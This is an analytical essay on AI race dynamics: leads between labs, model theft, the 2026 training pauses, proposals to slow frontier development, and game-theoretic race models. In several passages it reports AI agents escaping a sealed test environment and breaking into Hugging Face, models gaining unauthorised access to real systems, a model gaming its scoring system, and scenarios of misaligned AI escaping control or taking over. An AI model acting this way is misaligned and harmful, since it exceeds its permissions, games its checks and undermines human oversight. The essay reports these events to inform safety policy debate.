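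Forecasts from before the METR report gave low odds of acceleration. In August 2025 a panel of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of software) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, so someone who agrees with it could still expect the first such AI to build a successor only slightly better than itself.

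### From a lead of months to a decisive advantage

The strongest argument that one project would win is that a software explosion could quickly widen a small lead. In the example where the return is two and the first doubling takes six months, imagine that a second project follows the same path three months behind. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's. It is four times as efficient three months before the curve becomes vertical, and about 200 times as efficient a week before. As with Bostrom's equation, the lead in time stays the same throughout, and the leader never needs to buy another chip. Cunningham and colleagues warn that fairly small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to very large differences in power.

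Such a project might also escape notice, because it would not need new factories and could keep its best models for its own use while selling weaker ones. Christiano had expected competitors to see a takeoff coming and invest accordingly, but they can't respond to models they don't know about. IFP's report warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, and so concentrate power in that company.

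In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander accepted that a lead would be decisive in an extreme case, where China is six months ahead of the United States one evening and has fusion power and starships the next morning. He doubted this would happen, because chips are so often the limiting resource. In any other scenario, he thought AI would be like the stealth bomber, which left America's rivals with slightly worse aircraft. Nobody gained a lasting advantage by being first with electricity, cars or computers either.

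Like Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era, the comparison with bombers depends on how fast AI is improving. At Anthropic's doubled pace, a six-month lead equals only a year of progress at the old pace. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar point by dividing progress into numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If a new level arrives every month, a three-month lead is three levels, and if one arrives every week, it is about thirteen.

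Their doubts about a decisive strategic advantage are mostly about what the other side would do in the meantime and how long it takes to turn a clever AI into power over people. These questions matter even more if chips limit the explosion. Suppose the leader's software improves a hundredfold, then stops improving because the leader has no more computing power. A rival with as many chips reaches the same ceiling three months later. The leader has an enormous advantage for only those three months, so it has to use them to do something irreversible.

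#### Stolen models

Anyone who steals the files that make up a trained model, called weights, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined government from stealing them. On a common five-level scale of security, most experts place the companies at level two or three, and only level five would protect against the best-equipped states. They do not expect any company to reach level five with a few months of work. A rival could also close part of the gap without breaking in, by paying to use the leading model and training its own on the answers.

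Theft would be particularly effective in a software explosion, because the leader's whole advantage is in the software. A thief with as many chips as the leader, and people who knew how to use the stolen model, could run it equally well. But the copy would go out of date. If the leader's AI doubled in ability every month, a model stolen two months ago would be only a quarter as capable as the current one. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or improve the copy as quickly as the leader improved the original.

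The leader's AI could also help defend it by finding and fixing weaknesses in its computers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that nobody knows whether better AI will help attackers or defenders more. Their argument is therefore much stronger for the next year or two than for the later stages of an explosion. Theft before the explosion would also do the most damage to a careful project, because it would remove the lead that the project hoped to use for safety.

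#### Factories and submarines

An AI that designs a superb weapon still has to get somebody to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite historical research suggesting that countries have been slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends on having many important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has not advanced quickly enough to mass-produce them without people. New weapons also need power, materials and physical tests, and they may not work the first time.

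These delays belong in *T*, the time from the start of a takeoff to a position that nobody else can overturn. Suppose the software explosion takes four months, and building and testing the weapons takes another 18. *T* is then 22 months, even though the takeoff looks fast to anyone watching the software. A rival that starts six months late has 16 months to catch up, steal the designs or find allies.

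How convincing this is depends on which weapons a winner would need. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that a cyberweapon needs only a computer. An AI might also manipulate people or gain control of existing industries instead of building its own. Drones and missile defences would be slow to produce, but an AI might develop the ability to persuade generals more quickly. The essay suggests that the first decisive weapon will probably be one that people already foresee, since those would be easiest for a new AI to develop and its owner would be afraid to wait for something better.

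Even a large arsenal might not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. According to the essay, nuclear retaliation is a deterrent only if the victim's leaders are able and willing to order it, enough of their weapons survive the first attack, and the retaliation does damage that the attacker cares about. An attacker would have to remove at least one of these conditions, and could try to do so by killing the leaders, destroying every missile and submarine, or protecting itself with shelters and missile defences.

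AI could help with some of this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that it will make nuclear submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, and that fast autonomous weapons could disable the systems leaders use to give orders. But the attack would have to be almost perfect. If it had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 warheads, and each outcome were independent of the others, there would be only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all, and on average two would survive.

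Early in the Cold War, President Eisenhower balked at how many people an attack on the Soviet Union would kill. "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets," he said. The essay therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its owner might plausibly use it. This is sensible for predicting what a democracy would do, but a dictator or, as Bostrom had pointed out, an AI might have no such scruples.

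The essay also defines winning less demandingly than Bostrom did. The winner need not rule the world if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Disabling a few dozen data centres might achieve that for a while. But a nuclear power that expected to be left permanently powerless might retaliate anyway, so the leader would have to be sure that power would give in.

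Whoever is behind could use the same tactic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state facing permanent subordination would consider sabotaging the leader's data centres or even firing missiles at them. To act in time, the state would have to know what was happening inside those data centres. A leader that hid its best models and improved its security would be harder to sabotage, but it would leave a frightened rival with poorer information and fewer options short of missiles.

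#### Who would have the advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also answer the objection that an intelligence explosion could overcome all these obstacles by putting one side far enough ahead. They argue that a state or company has a decisive strategic advantage only if it stays in control of its AI, and that an explosion makes staying in control less likely. Alexander agreed, saying that everyone he knew who believed in a very fast takeoff expected it to end in disaster, because it would leave no time to correct mistakes.

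This is a strong argument against racing to gain power, but it doesn't reassure anyone who fears extinction, because an AI that escapes its owners' control could have the decisive advantage itself.

The need to keep control of its AI also limits what a leader can do with its lead. If a project three months ahead stopped for two weeks after each of six large improvements to test the new AI, it would use up nearly its whole lead, even if no rival stole anything.

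## How large the leads are and what pauses have cost, 2025–2026

Three months would be a long lead by recent standards. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times up to the summer of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

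A company can hold the lead for longer than any one of its models does. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro took first place in March 2026 and lost it seven weeks later to OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI was still narrowly ahead in mid-June.

The table lists some of the strongest models released in the first half of 2026. The last column shows how much later each was released than the first model from another company to score at least as high, based on Epoch's scores and release dates.

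| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Time behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April | 161.3 | None |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | 161.0 | 7 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February | 155.1 | 2 weeks |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 8 April | 154.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 16 June | 152.7 | 7 months |

Even the order at the top is uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.3 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro, which is about a week's progress at the pace since August 2025. But Epoch's margin of error puts GPT-5.5 Pro's score between 158 and 170, a range equal to about nine months' progress. Some of that error probably shifts every model's score in the same direction, so the order is more reliable than the scores. Still, a few of the 17 lead changes may be noise. In June 2026, the lead between the two strongest companies was arguably both close to zero and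 unknown, and the fear that any delay would be fatal is most plausible when either is true.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and suggested that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months. Some of the difference may arise because outside companies run the open models for testers, and a badly run copy performs worse than the original.

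The open-weight gap matters for safety because a careless builder can get a dangerous AI without winning the race. If the gap stays between four and eight months, a leading company that builds something dangerous will have roughly that long before anyone with enough chips can have it too.

### What the rankings leave out

These rankings mostly cover released models. During a takeoff, a company's best internal model would matter more, and outsiders may know very little about it.

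Anthropic was already training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and revealed in April that it could find software flaws without human help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post that is very critical of him. OpenAI led the public ranking for most of those months. If Amodei is right, Anthropic was actually ahead for part of the spring. But he has an obvious reason to remember his company as ahead, and OpenAI may have had a stronger unreleased model.

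Measuring leads by release dates makes careful companies look slower than they are. If two companies finish equally good models on the same day, and one releases its model at once while the other tests for four months, the second will seem to be four months behind. Its position in the race hasn't changed, provided it can keep using the model for research during the tests. A delay before release therefore mainly costs money, whereas a delay in training also slows progress.

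Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos to find and fix software flaws before the public had access to it. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in their software, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). AI probably caused much of the increase. In the early writers' scenarios, the first project with such an ability would use it to disable its rivals. Anthropic used its lead largely for repairs. This is weak evidence about a real takeoff, but it shows that a project with an advantage can choose not to use it offensively.

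### The summer pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their sealed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Some of this work resumed fairly quickly under stricter controls.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models the company meant to release. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

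OpenAI found signs in early August that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without a person guiding it. The company slowed Astra's development and delayed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

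OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how long the delays were. Experts estimated that the company used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing power to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

The computing power permanently needed for monitoring may matter more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. If a company with a fixed supply of chips monitored everything at that rate, it would get about 17 per cent less done, equivalent to another two-week pause every twelve weeks. OpenAI does not monitor everything and the figure varies a lot between tasks, so the real loss is smaller, but it continues after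 the pause is over.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused too. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and it had stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. (An environment here is a set of practice tasks with a way of scoring the results.) By the end of August most of this training had resumed, though some environments were still awaiting human review.

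Anthropic had already had delays earlier in the year. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its scoring system. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Despite all this, Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of the top of Epoch's index in June.

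#### What happened to their positions

In early September, just after the pauses, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, with Meta the next-best developer. Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped part of their training, but they were still ahead of every developer that had not announced a pause.

The pauses may still have set developers back. Fable 5.1 had probably finished training some time earlier and had spent the last few weeks being cleared for release, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. A September ranking therefore mostly reflects work from the spring and early summer. Any damage from an August pause would appear months later, in models that also benefited from new chips and new ideas.

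The damage might also be too small to detect. If OpenAI lost exactly two weeks, its scores would not show it, because two weeks of progress at the pace since August 2025 are worth about 0.6 points on Epoch's index, and the margin of error for a leading model is about 12 points wide.

The two leaders paused at about the same time. If each lost two or three weeks, the gap between them stayed roughly the same, and comparing them can't show what either would have lost by pausing alone. OpenAI then paused training again in September and shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of individual pauses.

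Most importantly, nobody was in a fast takeoff during the pauses of 2026. Yudkowsky and others feared a pause in the last weeks before an AI became able to improve itself explosively. A two-week pause in an ordinary summer might be harmless even if they were right about those weeks. The pauses do show that a leading company can briefly stop important work, announce it, and remain a leading company, which some people would have doubted in a contest this close.

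### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's next delay was longer, at least six weeks. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model acquires most of its basic abilities from a huge body of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic delayed in order to protect the new model from theft and align it better. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not good enough by January.

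He called six weeks "very substantial", because the gap between the leading American developers is seldom longer than a few months. Six weeks is also nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research, which he expected to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from making models more capable to making them safer, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

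Competitors kept releasing models during Anthropic's delay. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans. Google claimed that the last of them, released in November, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google must have trained these models earlier, so Anthropic's delay can't have caused their success. But a rival like Google could benefit if the delay were long.

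When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October, it told investors that it had delayed the new model by more than a month and that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It still raised $81.3 billion in November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning Amodei publicly announced the delay, though *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. Investors evidently did not think that a six-week delay would be fatal to the company. But they may have assumed that AI would keep improving gradually, so their confidence is not evidence about a fast takeoff.

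Amodei's own behaviour is more informative. He thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor without human help. If he also believed that the first company to reach that point would win everything within days, pausing for six weeks with rivals so close would be a very large gamble. He must therefore think either that no company is likely to reach that point during those weeks or that the first to do so will not win outright. Perhaps he also thinks that a badly aligned or stolen model would be worse than coming second.

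The main weakness of this example is that outsiders can't check it. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Its author still believed the company had delayed something, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. Companies often miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, and a company could describe some of that delay as caution.

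### Pausing only from in front

The idea that only a leader is in a position to stop has also influenced what companies promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. The company had earlier committed to pause training models that became too capable for it to keep safe. Many people took this as a promise to stop regardless of what others did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, made pausing depend on whether Anthropic had a significant lead.

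This turns the first section's point, that a project can delay for less time than its lead without falling behind, into company policy. The policy is sensible if the main danger is a reckless rival, but it makes caution least likely when the race is closest. If leads were only a few weeks, every leading company could honestly conclude that it was not far enough ahead to pause, and so no company would pause.

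The new version relies more on public reporting than on fixed promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic will publish a list of safety goals, described as "ambitious but achievable" but not as hard commitments, and report on whether it meets them. Anthropic will also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Its delay in November shows that a company may do more than its policy requires. But rivals can't plan around voluntary caution, because the company could reverse it.

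### A joint request for time

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies had publicly warned, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", that AI progress might accelerate beyond anybody's ability to understand or control the results. They thought governments and industry might need an option to buy time. But they wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and that the world lacked the tools to slow everybody together. Anthropic's co-founder Clark published the full statement.

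The signatories claimed that a delay would do too much harm to a company that delayed alone, not that any delay would be fatal. This weaker claim fits the measured leads much better. It also leads to a different remedy, a delay that applies to every company and so harms each one far less.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

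He thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers would have something real to study during a slowdown. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He partly agreed with Hanson, who wanted most safety work to wait for concrete systems.

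Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Letting in evaluators hardly slows a company down, so it was the easiest step to take without waiting for others.

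In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) rejected the plan Yudkowsky's institute had once pursued, which was to finish a safe AI before somebody else finished an unsafe one. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to show that careful practices were possible and to make competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He conceded that this worked best when Anthropic was in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi replied that Anthropic was drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He argued that a company can also set a good example from second place, so he did not think the benefit of leading justified speeding up the field.

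#### A speed limit on self-improvement

In his second essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research that would make future models more capable. Anthropic now waits 14 days, though safety research can start immediately. Amodei wants American law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend the wait.

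Such a law would lengthen *T*, the time a winner needs to become unassailable. With a wait of 60 days after each model, a company could complete at most about six rounds of improvement a year, and with 90 days about four. If it took ten rounds to get from the first self-improving AI to an unbeatable one, the waits alone would total 20 to 30 months. A company that started six weeks behind would have plenty of time to respond, so a short safety delay would no longer decide the outcome.

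The law would work less well if companies found ways to greatly improve an AI without training a new model, for instance with better tools. They could also disguise some capabilities research as safety research. One company would find it very hard to adopt the rule alone. The median model stays on top for about 49 days, so by the time a company could use its best model to build the next one, a competitor would often already be using a better one. Amodei's 14 days may be about as long a delay as a company can manage by itself.

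### Arguments against slowing down

In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that the United States could not risk losing its lead over China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. He asserted the winner-take-all premise without any claim about takeoff to support it. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

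Amodei partly agrees with them. He thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, and one of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants tighter controls on advanced chip sales to China and stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models, so that a slowdown does not let China take the lead.

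He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, and Epoch's average is seven months. He would like an extra year or two for safety research, which is longer than that lead. If American developers fell a year behind schedule while Chinese developers kept their pace, China would end up ahead. The plan would keep America in front only if China joined it or the controls also slowed China down by months.

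A third possibility is that Chinese companies would slow down because American ones did. A follower that learns from the leader's models and published research can't copy something that nobody has built yet. This could matter a lot if, as in Kokotajlo's motorway comparison, most of a car's speed comes from a wind that is blowing on everybody. Zvi considers the American lead larger than Amodei does, particularly if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Epoch's seven-month figure doesn't help with that question, because it measures how quickly Chinese companies catch up with existing models.

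Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* rejected Amodei's plan for almost the opposite reason to Trump's. The newspaper called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. This reading is hostile but understandable, because Amodei is asking China to cooperate on the pace of AI while arguing for export controls meant to keep it behind. A country has little reason to agree to a plan that it expects will keep it permanently in second place. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this would count as raising the enmity between the teams.

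Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, since factories, energy, minerals, engineers and allies would still matter. If AI became powerful enough to make them irrelevant, he saw no good reason to assume that the United States would still control it. I think his question is the right one for anyone who says that whoever wins AI wins, because a seven-month lead in test scores has not yet given anybody military domination.

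Other critics are less worried about the slowdown than about who would run it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that unrestrained competition was dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself, and he noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded a company that makes AI videos, objected to putting officials in charge instead. He thought nobody had explained how to keep the officials in check, and that rules only rich companies could afford to follow would protect those companies from new competitors.

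Independent evaluators are supposed to reduce some of this distrust by confirming that rivals have slowed down, which gives a company less reason to hurry. But by December Zvi thought the companies were not giving evaluators everything they had promised, because employee-like access also exposes commercial secrets. Those secrets are worth more in a close race, so companies become more reluctant to be inspected even though inspection would then be more useful to them.

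## What a delay costs when losing is survivable: race models since 2023

In several recent models of AI races, finishing second still has some value, whereas in "Racing to the Precipice" only the first AI mattered. A developer can then weigh what it would lose by delaying against the safety it would gain.

### How bad second place has to be

In a race between two equally capable developers, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing is worth nothing when *W* is 1 and as much as winning when *W* is 0. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

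If both developers pause for safety work, there is no disaster and each later has an even chance of winning. If either races, the chance of a safe outcome is 85 per cent, whoever finishes first. A developer that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

Keeping a mutual pause is worth

0.5 + 0.5(1 − *W*) = 1 − 0.5*W*,

and breaking it is worth

0.85 × [0.8 + 0.2(1 − *W*)] = 0.85 − 0.17*W*.

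Breaking the pause therefore benefits a developer only if *W* is more than about 0.45. If *W* is 1, the developer gets 0.5 by keeping the pause and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 by breaking it. If *W* is 0.2, it gets 0.9 by keeping the pause and 0.85 × 0.96 = 0.816 by breaking it. The table also includes the cases in which the rival races.

| What the two developers do | Payoff if *W* = 1 | Payoff if *W* = 0.2 |
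|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.680 | 0.816 |
| Both race | 0.425 | 0.765 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.170 | 0.714 |

When *W* is 1, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both paused. When *W* is 0.2, neither wants to break a mutual pause, but a developer that expects its rival to race will still race. A developer that pauses alone loses 60 per cent of what it would have got by racing when *W* is 1, but less than 7 per cent when *W* is 0.2.

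Nobody knows what *W* would be for superintelligence. It would be close to 1 if AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could start a war, for instance if the two sides disagree about which is stronger. The payoffs above don't include this risk. If breaking the pause also carried a 5 per cent chance of a war that left both sides with nothing, a side would gain from breaking it only if *W* were more than about 0.57.

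#### Four kinds of contest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analysed a fuller version in which two states decide whether to pause work on superintelligence. A safe win is still worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, but a disaster now brings a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1 because the loss from extinction may be much bigger than the gain from supremacy. One state can start ahead of the other. Racing adds a fixed amount to a state's capability and carries a 15 per cent risk of disaster if that state wins. They chose 15 per cent after reading surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimates for extinction alone are often about 5 per cent.

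They count only the winner's precautions, so a state that pauses and still wins is safe even if its rival raced. In the illustration above, that change alone would lower the threshold for *W* from 0.45 to 0.40.

Suppose the two states are equally capable, *W* is 1, and luck matters about as much as it did in the illustration. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, three things can happen:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race.
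- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause, and race otherwise.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that thinks extinction would be twice as bad as supremacy would be good should therefore be willing to join a pause, even in a strict winner-take-all contest, but only if it trusts its rival.

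In the fourth case, one state is well ahead, say by twice the boost a state gets from racing. The leader will pause even if its rival races, because it would still win 82 per cent of the time. But that pause lets the weaker state raise its own chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing, and it will do so if *C* is below about 3.9.

Roussel and colleagues found that a pause is easier to sustain when the outcome of the race is less predictable. They describe this unpredictability as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one of the two states always wins, so more uncertainty only makes luck more important relative to effort. They also assume that the race happens once and ends with the first superintelligence.

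They argue that the perceived size of *C* is growing. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park. This shows that people are worried, but a government can be worried and still think that *W* is close to 1, as President Trump's remark about winning AI suggests. The research institute RAND separately modelled the choice between a first-mover advantage and the dangers of AI, and suggested that incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

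### When a bigger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about *C*. In Tan's model, two players are close to launching an AI worth *V*, at a cost of *I* to whoever launches it. It is safe with probability *p*. If it isn't, both players lose *D*. The player that did not launch gets a share *f* of the prize, which Tan expects to be about zero. Launching is worth

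(1 − *f*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*,

and letting the rival launch is worth

*fpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Suppose *p* is 0.85, *V* is 2, *I* is 1, *D* is 10, and the loser gets nothing. Launching is worth −0.8, but letting the rival launch is worth −1.5, so the player launches. With these numbers, a player will launch any AI worth more than about 1.2, although launching has a positive expected value only above about 2.9. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 100, the lower threshold stays at about 1.2 and the upper one rises to about 19, so a worse disaster only widens the range in which players launch at an expected loss.

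The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other will immediately launch something equally dangerous. It doesn't depend on winner-take-all, since it happens whatever the value of *f*. Tan defends the assumption by saying the race is already under way. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, both states can hold back, and then the size of the disaster matters a great deal.

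Several of Tan's other results do depend on second place being worth almost nothing. In the example above, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets 37.5 per cent of the prize, which is 60 per cent of the winner's share and corresponds to a *W* of 0.4. The share needed grows with the size of the disaster but never exceeds a half. Tan suggests that a windfall clause, much like the profit-sharing promise Bostrom proposed, could provide it. Tan also predicts that a frightening but survivable accident would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction would lose its main support if second place were worth having.

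Tan's other remedy is a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it launches without an independent safety certificate. Because the launcher's own loss cancels out of its decision, the deposit in a strict winner-take-all race has to equal both players' losses, or 2*D*, which is 20 in the example. If the loser keeps a fifth of the prize, the same formulas give a deposit of about 9.3. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks deposits would work best for disasters that people could survive.

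The model also covers a careful developer that distrusts its rival. If the developer thinks its own AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 75 per cent, *D* no longer cancels. With a *D* of 10, it would rather launch an AI of almost no commercial value than let the rival go first. The more it fears a disaster, the sooner it launches. Launching early is reasonable if the developer is right about the two safety levels, but both developers can believe that their own AI is the safer one.

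### Companies that can see each other slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies with no final launch. Each company chooses how fast to advance at every moment, while safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays level with safety research or behind it. Once it gets ahead, a disaster that ends both companies' profits can happen at any time. Each company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, so a company that falls behind earns less but still earns something.

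Whether companies race depends on how the danger compares with the extra growth from racing. Suppose that racing, instead of keeping pace with safety, adds 20 percentage points a year to a company's profit growth if its rival doesn't speed up, but only 10 if the rival does, and that the danger is constant whenever a company is ahead of safety. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, the companies will not keep to a safe pace forever if the danger is below about 10 per cent a year. Between 10 and 20 per cent, both racing and pacing are stable, so each company does what it expects the other to do. Above 20 per cent, pacing is still stable but racing regardless is not.

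The leader has to give up its lead to start the pacing. It slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and then they advance together. In one example, the rival intends to race whatever happens. A leader that lets the rival catch up and then resumes racing ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is far from fatal, but a company that cares only about profit will still refuse to take it.

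Greater danger can slow this race but not Tan's, because here the leader's speed determines the present danger. If the leader slows down, nobody is ahead of safety until the rival overtakes it, whereas Tan's players gain no time by waiting.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also considered companies that can see each other's models only after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the further a company can get ahead before its rival responds. If the danger is high enough, the companies can keep to a safe pace however long the delay, but if the danger is moderate, they cannot do so once the delay exceeds a certain length. This supports Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside each company, although evaluators help here only if rivals learn what they find.

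The model leaves out some reasons for hope and some for worry. It assumes that the companies care only about their profits, and leaders who also minded killing people would slow down more readily. But it also assumes that there are only two companies and that nothing they do affects safety research.

### Putting months on the cost

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to attach dates and percentages to a race like this. Three American companies go through a takeoff that starts with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 between those points. The danger at any moment is

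*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*).

The first term, *h*(*F*), is the monthly danger of having an AI of that capability. The second is the danger of making it more capable, which grows with the speed of progress. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the companies' usual rate adds about 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

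A delay therefore lets researchers learn more before they reach each level of capability, but the world also spends longer living with AI that might already be dangerous. A complete pause removes the risk from advancing to a higher level. The risk from existing AI continues, though it shrinks as researchers learn.

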